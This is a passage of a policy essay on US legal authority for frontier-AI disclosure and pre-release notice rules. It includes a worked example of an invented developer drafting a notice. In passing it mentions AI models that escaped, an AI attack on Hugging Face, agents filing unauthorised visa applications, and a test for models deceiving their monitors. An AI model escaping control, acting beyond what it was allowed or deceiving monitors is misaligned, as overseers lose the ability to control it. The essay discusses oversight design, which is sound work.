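| What other people may do with published weights | Emissions by suppliers and customers | Doubtful |

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, contains some of each kind. A company challenging it could argue that a summary of catastrophic risk is a prediction on a disputed subject, much like the climate risk reports. California could reply that the law defines catastrophe by deaths and financial damage, does not ask for a political opinion, and lets the developer choose its own method for reporting on a product it sells. These are good answers, but the state would have less evidence than it had for emissions, because SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months and nobody has shown that publishing risk summaries makes AI models safer.

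The first test for AI is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, the separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the summaries probably help customers compare products, but said it was too early to decide whether the law demands more than necessary. He also said xAI might still win.

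The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at the appeal hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no decision as of 28 November. A broad ruling for xAI could undermine the Californian, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* notes. A ruling for California would give those laws only limited support, because a catastrophic risk assessment is partly a judgement, unlike the source of a dataset, which is a fact.

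Not all free-speech advocates side with the companies. The brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) from the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports transparency on the ground that people need information about systems that shape what they read.

### Keeping a filing secret

xAI also argues that AB 2013 destroys its trade secrets. National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026) quotes its complaint that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how companies train their models. The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found xAI's claims too general, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. It did not help xAI that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries.

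The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and trade secrets can count as property. Whether a forced disclosure is a taking depends largely on what the company could expect when it handed over the information. The main precedent is a 1984 Supreme Court case about pesticide data. Companies had a claim over data they submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality, but not over data they submitted after the law gave notice that the government might disclose it. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers companies' expectations along with AB2013's application to models released before it passed.

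Suppose a developer files its test results in March 2027 under a law that guarantees confidentiality. If Congress changes the law in 2028 and the agency publishes the results, the developer has a strong claim to compensation. If the original law had said that the agency would publish a summary, the developer would have little basis for a claim over that summary. A pre-release rule therefore has an advantage over a law that applies retroactively to old models, because the developer knows the terms before it files.

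Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. Agencies can withhold classified records, trade secrets and confidential business information, so they could probably withhold most of a developer's filing. The act gives them much less basis for withholding the rules themselves. On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked four agencies for the text of the federal review framework, a list of its participants, and its legal basis. It sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) says that the framework is not classified, and the group is not seeking the classified benchmark or threshold.

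The complaint's best argument is that courts cannot review rules they cannot identify. The complaint adds that outside researchers studying how OpenAI's models escaped in July do not know whether the government tests for the same behaviour. The government could argue that even unclassified procedures might help a developer or an attacker guess what the testers look for. That could justify redacting some passages, but hardly withholding the whole document. The lawsuit concerns the government's rules, so a victory for Protect Democracy would not settle how well the law protects a company's test results.

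Legal confidentiality also does not prevent theft. A filing about a model skilled at hacking might describe unrepaired software flaws, and an agency that collected such filings from every large developer would attract spies. The argument for filing anyway is that the developer already holds the same information, and the NSA probably guards secrets better than a technology company does. But filing creates another copy, and other agencies may be less careful. Under the June 2026 order, the government promises to protect what developers share, but outsiders cannot judge the safeguards until the framework is published.

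### What existing statutes can reach

Without a new act of Congress, an agency has to rely on statutes that were not written with AI models in mind. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) that existing laws might achieve some of the goals of a licensing and tracking system, but that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation. The laws they considered particularly promising include one for gathering information, one for controlling exports and one for emergencies.

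Of these, the Defense Production Act is the best fit for a notice requirement. It lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence, and it protects confidential business information. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under it requiring developers of very large models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, apparently before any court had ruled on it.

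Supporters of that approach can point out that frontier models now clearly matter to defence. Opponents can reply that Congress wanted to learn whether the country could make enough steel or ammunition, not to supervise the safety of commercial software. Even on the supporters' reading, the power to collect information does not include the power to make a developer delay a release.

Export control law allows the Commerce Department to require a licence. Loveless writes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that the best case for using this power on AI models is that export rules have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also found the legal authority plausible, though he thought the facts behind the Anthropic directive were unclear.

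The case against the directive depends on what counts as an export, because a customer of a hosted model never receives the model itself. According to an essay on the blog of the Harvard Law Review, the directive therefore fits poorly with the rules' definitions of "export" and "release", especially since BIS has said that merely potential access is not a release. The essay suggests that the department could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items instead. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said in its *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) that BIS lacked clear legal authority to control transfers of AI systems. The committee was promoting a bill to fill that gap, so it had a reason to emphasize it, but its statement will be useful to anyone who challenges the next directive.

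Export law is also harder to apply to published model weights, where the danger is greatest, than to hosted models, because it generally excludes software that its owner has published openly. It restricts release to foreigners, so a company that could verify its users' nationality could release a model to Americans without an export licence.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. It would suit an order against a foreign developer better than a general notification rule for American companies. The act exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because of that exemption. Whether model weights count as informational materials is unsettled, as is whether they count as speech.

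Courts sometimes overrule the government even when it cites national security. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that a court struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. But the June export directive ended before any court ruled on it, so Commerce can still claim the same power over another model.

A new statute could settle whether an agency has the authority to demand this information. One bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to give the Energy Department their code, weights and training data on request. Developers could still make trade secret arguments. If the statute also made them wait before publishing weights, they could make Bernstein's argument too.

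The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch temporarily restrict a model, with mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Limited duration and court review are close to the safeguards in the 1965 film case, so the restriction would be easier to defend if judges decided that model weights are speech.

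## Drafting a pre-release notice for a frontier model

If Congress passed a law requiring notice before the release of a dangerous model, and courts upheld its waiting period, the developer would still have to draft the notice. This example follows an invented developer, Marram, which plans to release a model called Marram 3 in spring 2027. Marram earns $300 million a year and spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research and development, including $400 million on training compute. It trained Marram 3 with 6 × 10^25 operations, including fine-tuning. The test results and procedures are also invented.

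Four proposals from 2026 cover parts of a pre-release notice. In the summer, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June and showed members of Congress a draft bill based on it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. OpenAI also published *A blueprint for a federal framework* in June, and Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines it provision by provision. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) in August.

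| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic | OpenAI | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Models above 10^25 operations, if the developer has $500 million in AI revenue or spends $1 billion a year on AI research | The most capable models, with no threshold given | Developers with a model at 10^26 operations and $100 million in yearly training costs |
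| Before release | Public report by release day | Public report on release | Government evaluation with a deadline | Government examination against federal standards |
| Internal use | Summary every three months | Report every six months, covering much riskier internal models | Periodic outside assessment | Same rules as public release, plus quarterly filings on automated research |
| Power to stop a model | Order by the commerce secretary | Several options in June; a judge's order in the draft bill | None | Emergency order, then a court |
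| Incident report | 72 hours | 15 days | No deadline given | "Promptly" |

### Choosing the trigger

Marram 3 falls below the compute threshold in two of these proposals, regardless of its capabilities. The House bill would also make it hard to cover such models later, because it requires the Commerce Department to review its thresholds at least every two years but only allows it to raise them, even though the compute threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient.

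An alternative is to decide which developers are covered before deciding which of their models are. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended this in May, arguing that a system's abilities depend on the underlying model, the software around it ("scaffolding") and compute together. According to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, the proposal covered companies that spend at least $100 million a year on compute for frontier training or earn at least $500 million a year from AI.

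Marram meets the example's $100 million spending test, so it must file for any model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones in one of four areas: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research. It must also file if it offers a comparable model with materially weaker safeguards. Anthropic proposes nearly the same test for deciding when a developer must publish a system card.

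The usual objection is that such rules protect large companies from small ones. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's blueprint, whose audits and evaluations could be an expensive barrier for a start-up about to reach the frontier. If a notice cost $3 million to prepare, it would take 0.25% of Marram's research budget but 10% of a start-up's $30 million budget. The spending test exempts the start-up. But a small company could give someone else's published model a dangerous ability for very little money, so the regulator needs the power to designate individual models, as the European Commission can.

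A company that grows past $100 million would still face the whole cost at once. The government could pay for the outside testing in a company's first notice. The company could also draft from a sample safety framework for a hypothetical developer, which METR (2025) released into the public domain. Its example wording is based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice.

### Counting internal deployment

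Marram's staff start using the model for programming on Monday 1 February, two months before any customer does. Under the House bill, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so Marram could wait until its next quarterly summary to report this internal use. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) argued that developers should tell government AI safety institutes about the precursors of dangerous abilities as soon as internal tests find them.

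The example requires a two-page notice within four business days of the model's first use for anything other than testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation sets the same deadline for reporting material changes in automated research. Marram files by Friday 5 February, listing what staff use the model for, which outside systems it can reach, its test results so far, and whether it is helping to build the next model. Staff can keep working in the meantime. "Testing" still needs a narrow definition, or Marram could label six months of programming as a test.

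Pressure to go further is growing. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a risk assessment before internal deployment and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor (Common Dreams, 2026, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

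The objection about foreign rivals is strongest here, because delaying internal use would slow a company's own research but not a Chinese laboratory's. Amodei accepts part of this argument, since he opposes a full pause because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. He still thinks developers should slow down, and Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. A company with a comfortable lead can delay more easily than one without. The example leaves out the longer wait but requires Marram to report the date on which the model starts work on its successor. If Congress later wants a waiting period, it will know how long developers usually take to reach that point.

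### Setting the filing date and the wait

Marram files the main notice on Monday 1 March and may give outsiders access from Wednesday 31 March, 30 days later. The regulator can extend the wait once, by up to 30 days, if it gives a specific written reason. Its questions do not pause the wait, so it ends by Friday 30 April at the latest.

This 30-day wait is stricter than the House bill or Anthropic's framework, which let a developer publish its report on release day. It is also the longest period that the June 2026 order suggests for government access. Marram can prepare its servers during the wait, but it can't file until it has finished testing, so the wait will probably delay the launch by a few weeks.

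American competitors above the spending threshold would face the same delay. A foreign company that sells access to American customers should face it too, or the law would handicap domestic firms. The US government cannot impose the delay on a model that a foreign company offers only abroad. Delaying hosted access by a month would therefore put Marram at some competitive disadvantage, though a smaller one than delaying research would, because its engineers keep using the model throughout.

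### Reporting test results and their uncertainty

The most important field lists the test results for each risk area, the range of true values consistent with them, and a level that Marram set before testing. If the range reaches that level, Marram has to apply the stronger safeguards.

| Test | Result | Plausible range | Level set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a simulated company network | 6 of 40 attempts (15%) | 7% to 29% | 20% |
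| Novices carrying out harmless steps that resemble weapon-making | 11 of 30 succeeded with the model, 7 of 30 without | 10 points worse to 36 points better with the model | 15 points better |
| Deceiving its monitors when that would help it finish a task | 0 of 300 runs | 0% to 1% | 0.5% |
| Research tasks that take an expert a day | 9 of 20 (45%) | 26% to 66% | 75% |

Only the research result is clearly below its level once uncertainty is included, though Marram could present all four results as reassuring because every measured value is below its level. The biology trial is too small to distinguish a useless model from a very helpful one. The 300 honest runs do not rule out deception in 1% of runs, which would mean 10,000 cases a day if people gave the model a million tasks a day.

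The rule gives Marram a reason to test more. If it made 400 attempts on the network and succeeded at the same rate, the range would narrow to between 12% and 19%, and the lighter safeguards would be enough. For deception, about 600 runs with no cases would lower the top of the range to 0.5%.

These ranges allow for chance but not for weak testing, which can miss an ability altogether. The field must therefore describe how hard the testers tried:

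> Four engineers spent six weeks trying to raise the network score. They used a version of the model that does not refuse requests, gave it professional hacking tools, and allowed $200 of computing per attempt. The score was still rising when they stopped.

The last sentence is probably the most useful in the notice, because it shows that 15% is likely too low. A company would not volunteer this information, so the form should include a direct question about whether the score had stopped rising.

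An outside evaluator adds a section that Marram may not edit. Anthropic would have evaluators publish their own review, stating whether they disagree with the developer's risk assessment and whether its redactions are appropriate. In this example, the evaluator also states how much time it had and what Marram did not let it see.

A neat table of results can still give false assurance. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises over the past two years. The group is campaigning for federal standards, but the Future of Life Institute's index found much the same. Marram therefore cannot change a level after filing without a new notice. The public summary also opens by stating that no government body has approved the model. The European register of crypto white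 papers carries a similar warning.

Fixed levels can still be poorly chosen. Americans for Responsible Innovation would have the government set minimum standards and update them regularly without ever reducing the margin of safety. That is better in the long term than letting Marram choose 20%, but it depends on measurements that barely exist for some risks. Khan notes that researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself, and warns that a neutral law based on industry-written benchmarks would in effect be an industry regime. For now, developers can propose levels and the regulator can publish them side by side, so that an unusually lax one stands out.

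### Describing safeguards and staged access

Because the network result could be above its level, Marram adds a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking. The entry reads:

> Ten outside testers spent three weeks trying to get past the filter and found three ways to do it. We have closed two, but not yet the third, which works about once in 50 attempts. If anyone reports another, we will close it or switch off the hacking functions within 24 hours.

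Government testers spent weeks on Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic still withdrew it three days after launch. A developer should therefore assume that someone will get past its safeguards, even if a regulator might prefer to read that the filter has no known weaknesses. This makes the promised response time at least as important as the test result.

Marram also limits who can use the model at first:

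| Planned date | Who gets access | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 40 organisations that defend computer networks | Two weeks with no unresolved way past the filter, apart from the one in the notice |
| 14 April | 5,000 business customers whose identity Marram has checked | Two more weeks on the same condition, with no test result above the ranges in the notice |
| 28 April | The public | None |

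The House bill lets a developer postpone its public report while it offers a model confidentially for security reasons, as long as the government receives the report first. In the example, Marram does the same during the first stage and publishes its summary on 14 April. Marram chooses the 40 organisations using criteria stated in the notice, so a rejected hospital or bank can see why it was turned down.

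### Monitoring, incidents and withdrawal

The monitoring field needs numbers, as it did for the bank's custody service. Marram promises that an analyst will review any account within two hours of the filter flagging it for the fifth time in a day. If analysts confirm 25 hacking attempts in a day, Marram switches off the hacking functions for everyone in the newest stage. It also monitors its own tests, and software halts any run in which the model contacts an outside address not on an approved list.

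The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. In Anthropic's framework, as in California's law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, while the House bill counts any "loss of control". OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified under the House bill but probably not under Anthropic's framework. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited it to explain why the federal task force is considering compulsory reports.

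Marram's notice defines an incident as any unauthorised action by the model on somebody else's system, any theft of its weights, or any test result above the ranges in the notice. Marram phones the regulator within 24 hours and sends a written report within 72. Test results above the ranges count, although they harm nobody, because they show that the regulator relied on a wrong estimate.

The last of these fields names the people who can withdraw the model:

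> The duty operations manager can end all outside access without asking anyone. A deputy is on call at all times. In a drill on 18 February, ending access took 9 minutes on our own servers. It took 2 hours 50 minutes on the servers of a cloud company that also sells the model, because its night staff did not recognise our code word. We will repeat the drill before 31 March.

A notice that gave only the nine-minute figure, which is accurate for Marram's servers, would be misleading about the model. The entry also has to cover agents that are already running, because closing the login page does not stop an agent that a customer has set to work overnight.

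### Deciding who reads the notice

The full notice goes to CAISI, where one named reviewer is responsible for the reply. The NSA receives the hacking results, and government weapons scientists receive the biology results. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report safety-critical information to industry and civil society as well as to government. Marram's public summary partly does this, but omits details that would help an attacker. Marram can also send the notice to Britain's AI Security Institute, since Anthropic already submits its models to both CAISI and the Institute before release.

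The workload looks manageable. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each filed four notices a year, and each notice occupied six reviewers for four weeks, CAISI would need about 11 full-time reviewers, or perhaps 25 to handle several notices at once. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the centre, which would pay for far more than that. Khan sees hiring experts whom AI companies also want, and setting up classified computing, as the harder problem. She suggests that, because there are so few developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves, more quickly and independently than a new industry of private auditors.

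### Fixing the silence rule

OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI's evaluation compulsory but let a developer release its model without penalty if the centre missed its deadline. Khan objects that the requirement would then be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension. The EPA's rule is the opposite: companies must wait for its review even after the deadline passes, which has left hundreds of new chemicals in a queue.

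In the example, if CAISI has not replied by 31 March, Marram may give access to the 40 organisations, which is the stage it can most easily reverse. It must hold back the other two stages until CAISI replies or 30 April, whichever comes first.

CAISI can comment on the model and extend the wait, but it can't refuse permission. Stopping a release takes a separate emergency power, and the proposals differ on how soon a court should get involved. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order. The House bill would let the commerce secretary act alone for up to 45 days, and courts could review that first order only on constitutional grounds until a final one replaced it. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let an order take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. The 72-hour limit suits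 a hosted model best, because officials could act the same day and a judge would hear the case within weeks.

The draft bill also has a high threshold, requiring that the model pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed so far has done harm on that scale. The test concerns future risk, so it doesn't require a past incident of that size, but officials would struggle to prove that such a disaster was imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the House bill. Both bills would bar other agencies from restricting a model on such grounds, which would make it much harder for the government to repeat the export directive that took Fable 5 offline. Developers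 might accept a waiting period in exchange for that protection.

### Listing the changes that need a new filing

Marram will update the model every few weeks, and a 30-day wait for each update would be unworkable. It therefore lists the changes that need a new notice:

- a test result above the ranges in the original notice;
- a weaker safeguard, including one that Marram removes for a single customer;
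- new powers, such as making payments or working unattended for more than a day; and
- letting customers fine-tune the model or download its weights.

Marram records every other change in a log that CAISI can inspect. A medical-device maker with a change control plan has a similar arrangement. Marram runs the four tests on every update, including those it expects to be harmless. It compares each result with the original notice, so it can't let the network score creep up by two points a month without ever filing.

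### Publishing the weights

If Marram later lets anyone download Marram 3, several of its earlier answers become useless, because Marram can't monitor people who run the model on their own computers, cut them off or replace a broken filter. Khan identifies this as a gap in OpenAI's blueprint, whose incident reports rely on the developer being able to see how people use the model. The House bill treats the release of weights as a substantial modification that requires a new report, but lets the developer publish the report on the same day as the weights.

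In the example, Marram must file 90 days ahead. It files on Tuesday 1 June and may publish the weights from Monday 30 August if CAISI has replied. If all goes to plan, the public will have used the hosted version for about four months by then, so the notice can include real evidence of misuse. If CAISI has not replied by 30 August, Marram must wait until 29 September. After that it may publish unless the government has persuaded a court to extend the wait. Requiring the government to go to court should make the rule easier to defend as a restraint on speech.

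The tests also change, because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. Marram therefore has to report what the model can do without them. Its testers spend $100,000 on extra training to make the model better at hacking, and the network score rises from 15% to 35%. Marram then has to explain why publishing the model is still acceptable.

Marram might answer that a foreign model with the same score is already available to download. If the two models did equally well on the same test after the same extra training, holding back Marram's would protect little and could drive users away from American developers, so CAISI could shorten the wait to 30 days. But this concession would let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. CAISI should be able to refuse it when the foreign model is only a few weeks old, because defenders may not yet have fixed the flaws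 that model can find.

### A model that is better than its notice

On Tuesday 20 April, a security company among the 40 organisations connects Marram 3 to its own agent software. The model breaks into 22 of the 40 test networks, or 55%, with a plausible range of 40% to 69%. Marram's notice gave a range of 7% to 29%. Its engineers had used good tools, but not the security company's software.

The security company phones Marram at 11 a.m. By 11:15 the duty manager has switched off the hacking functions for the 5,000 business customers. Marram phones CAISI that afternoon and sends its written report by 11 a.m. on Friday. The public launch on 28 April can't go ahead, because a test result is now above the range in the notice. Marram files a new notice on Monday 3 May for the model with a stronger filter, and the wait ends on Wednesday 2 June, five weeks after the planned launch.

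The notice did not prevent the mistake, and the business customers had the model for six days. Marram can search its logs for anyone who did what the security company did, and it would have had no such logs if it had published the weights in March. An emergency order would have been hard to obtain, because a high score on test networks does not prove that a disaster is imminent. Marram acted within minutes because it had already written down what it would do.

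### A regulator that is late

In another version of events, three other developers also file in early March, and by 31 March CAISI has tested Marram 3 for biology but not for hacking. Under OpenAI's rule, Marram could open the model to everyone that day. Under a rule like the EPA's, the model would have no launch date. Under the example's rule, the 40 organisations get access on 31 March, the business customers on 30 April and the public on 14 May, 16 days later than planned. If each day of delay costs Marram $500,000, the late reply costs it $8 million.

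That would be a heavy burden to impose because of a regulator's staffing problem, and CAISI might start to treat 60 days as its normal deadline. The law could discourage this by requiring CAISI to publish every missed deadline and refund the filing fee, as the EPA must. The delay could also be useful. If the security company made its discovery on 20 April in this version, the 5,000 business customers would not yet have the model.
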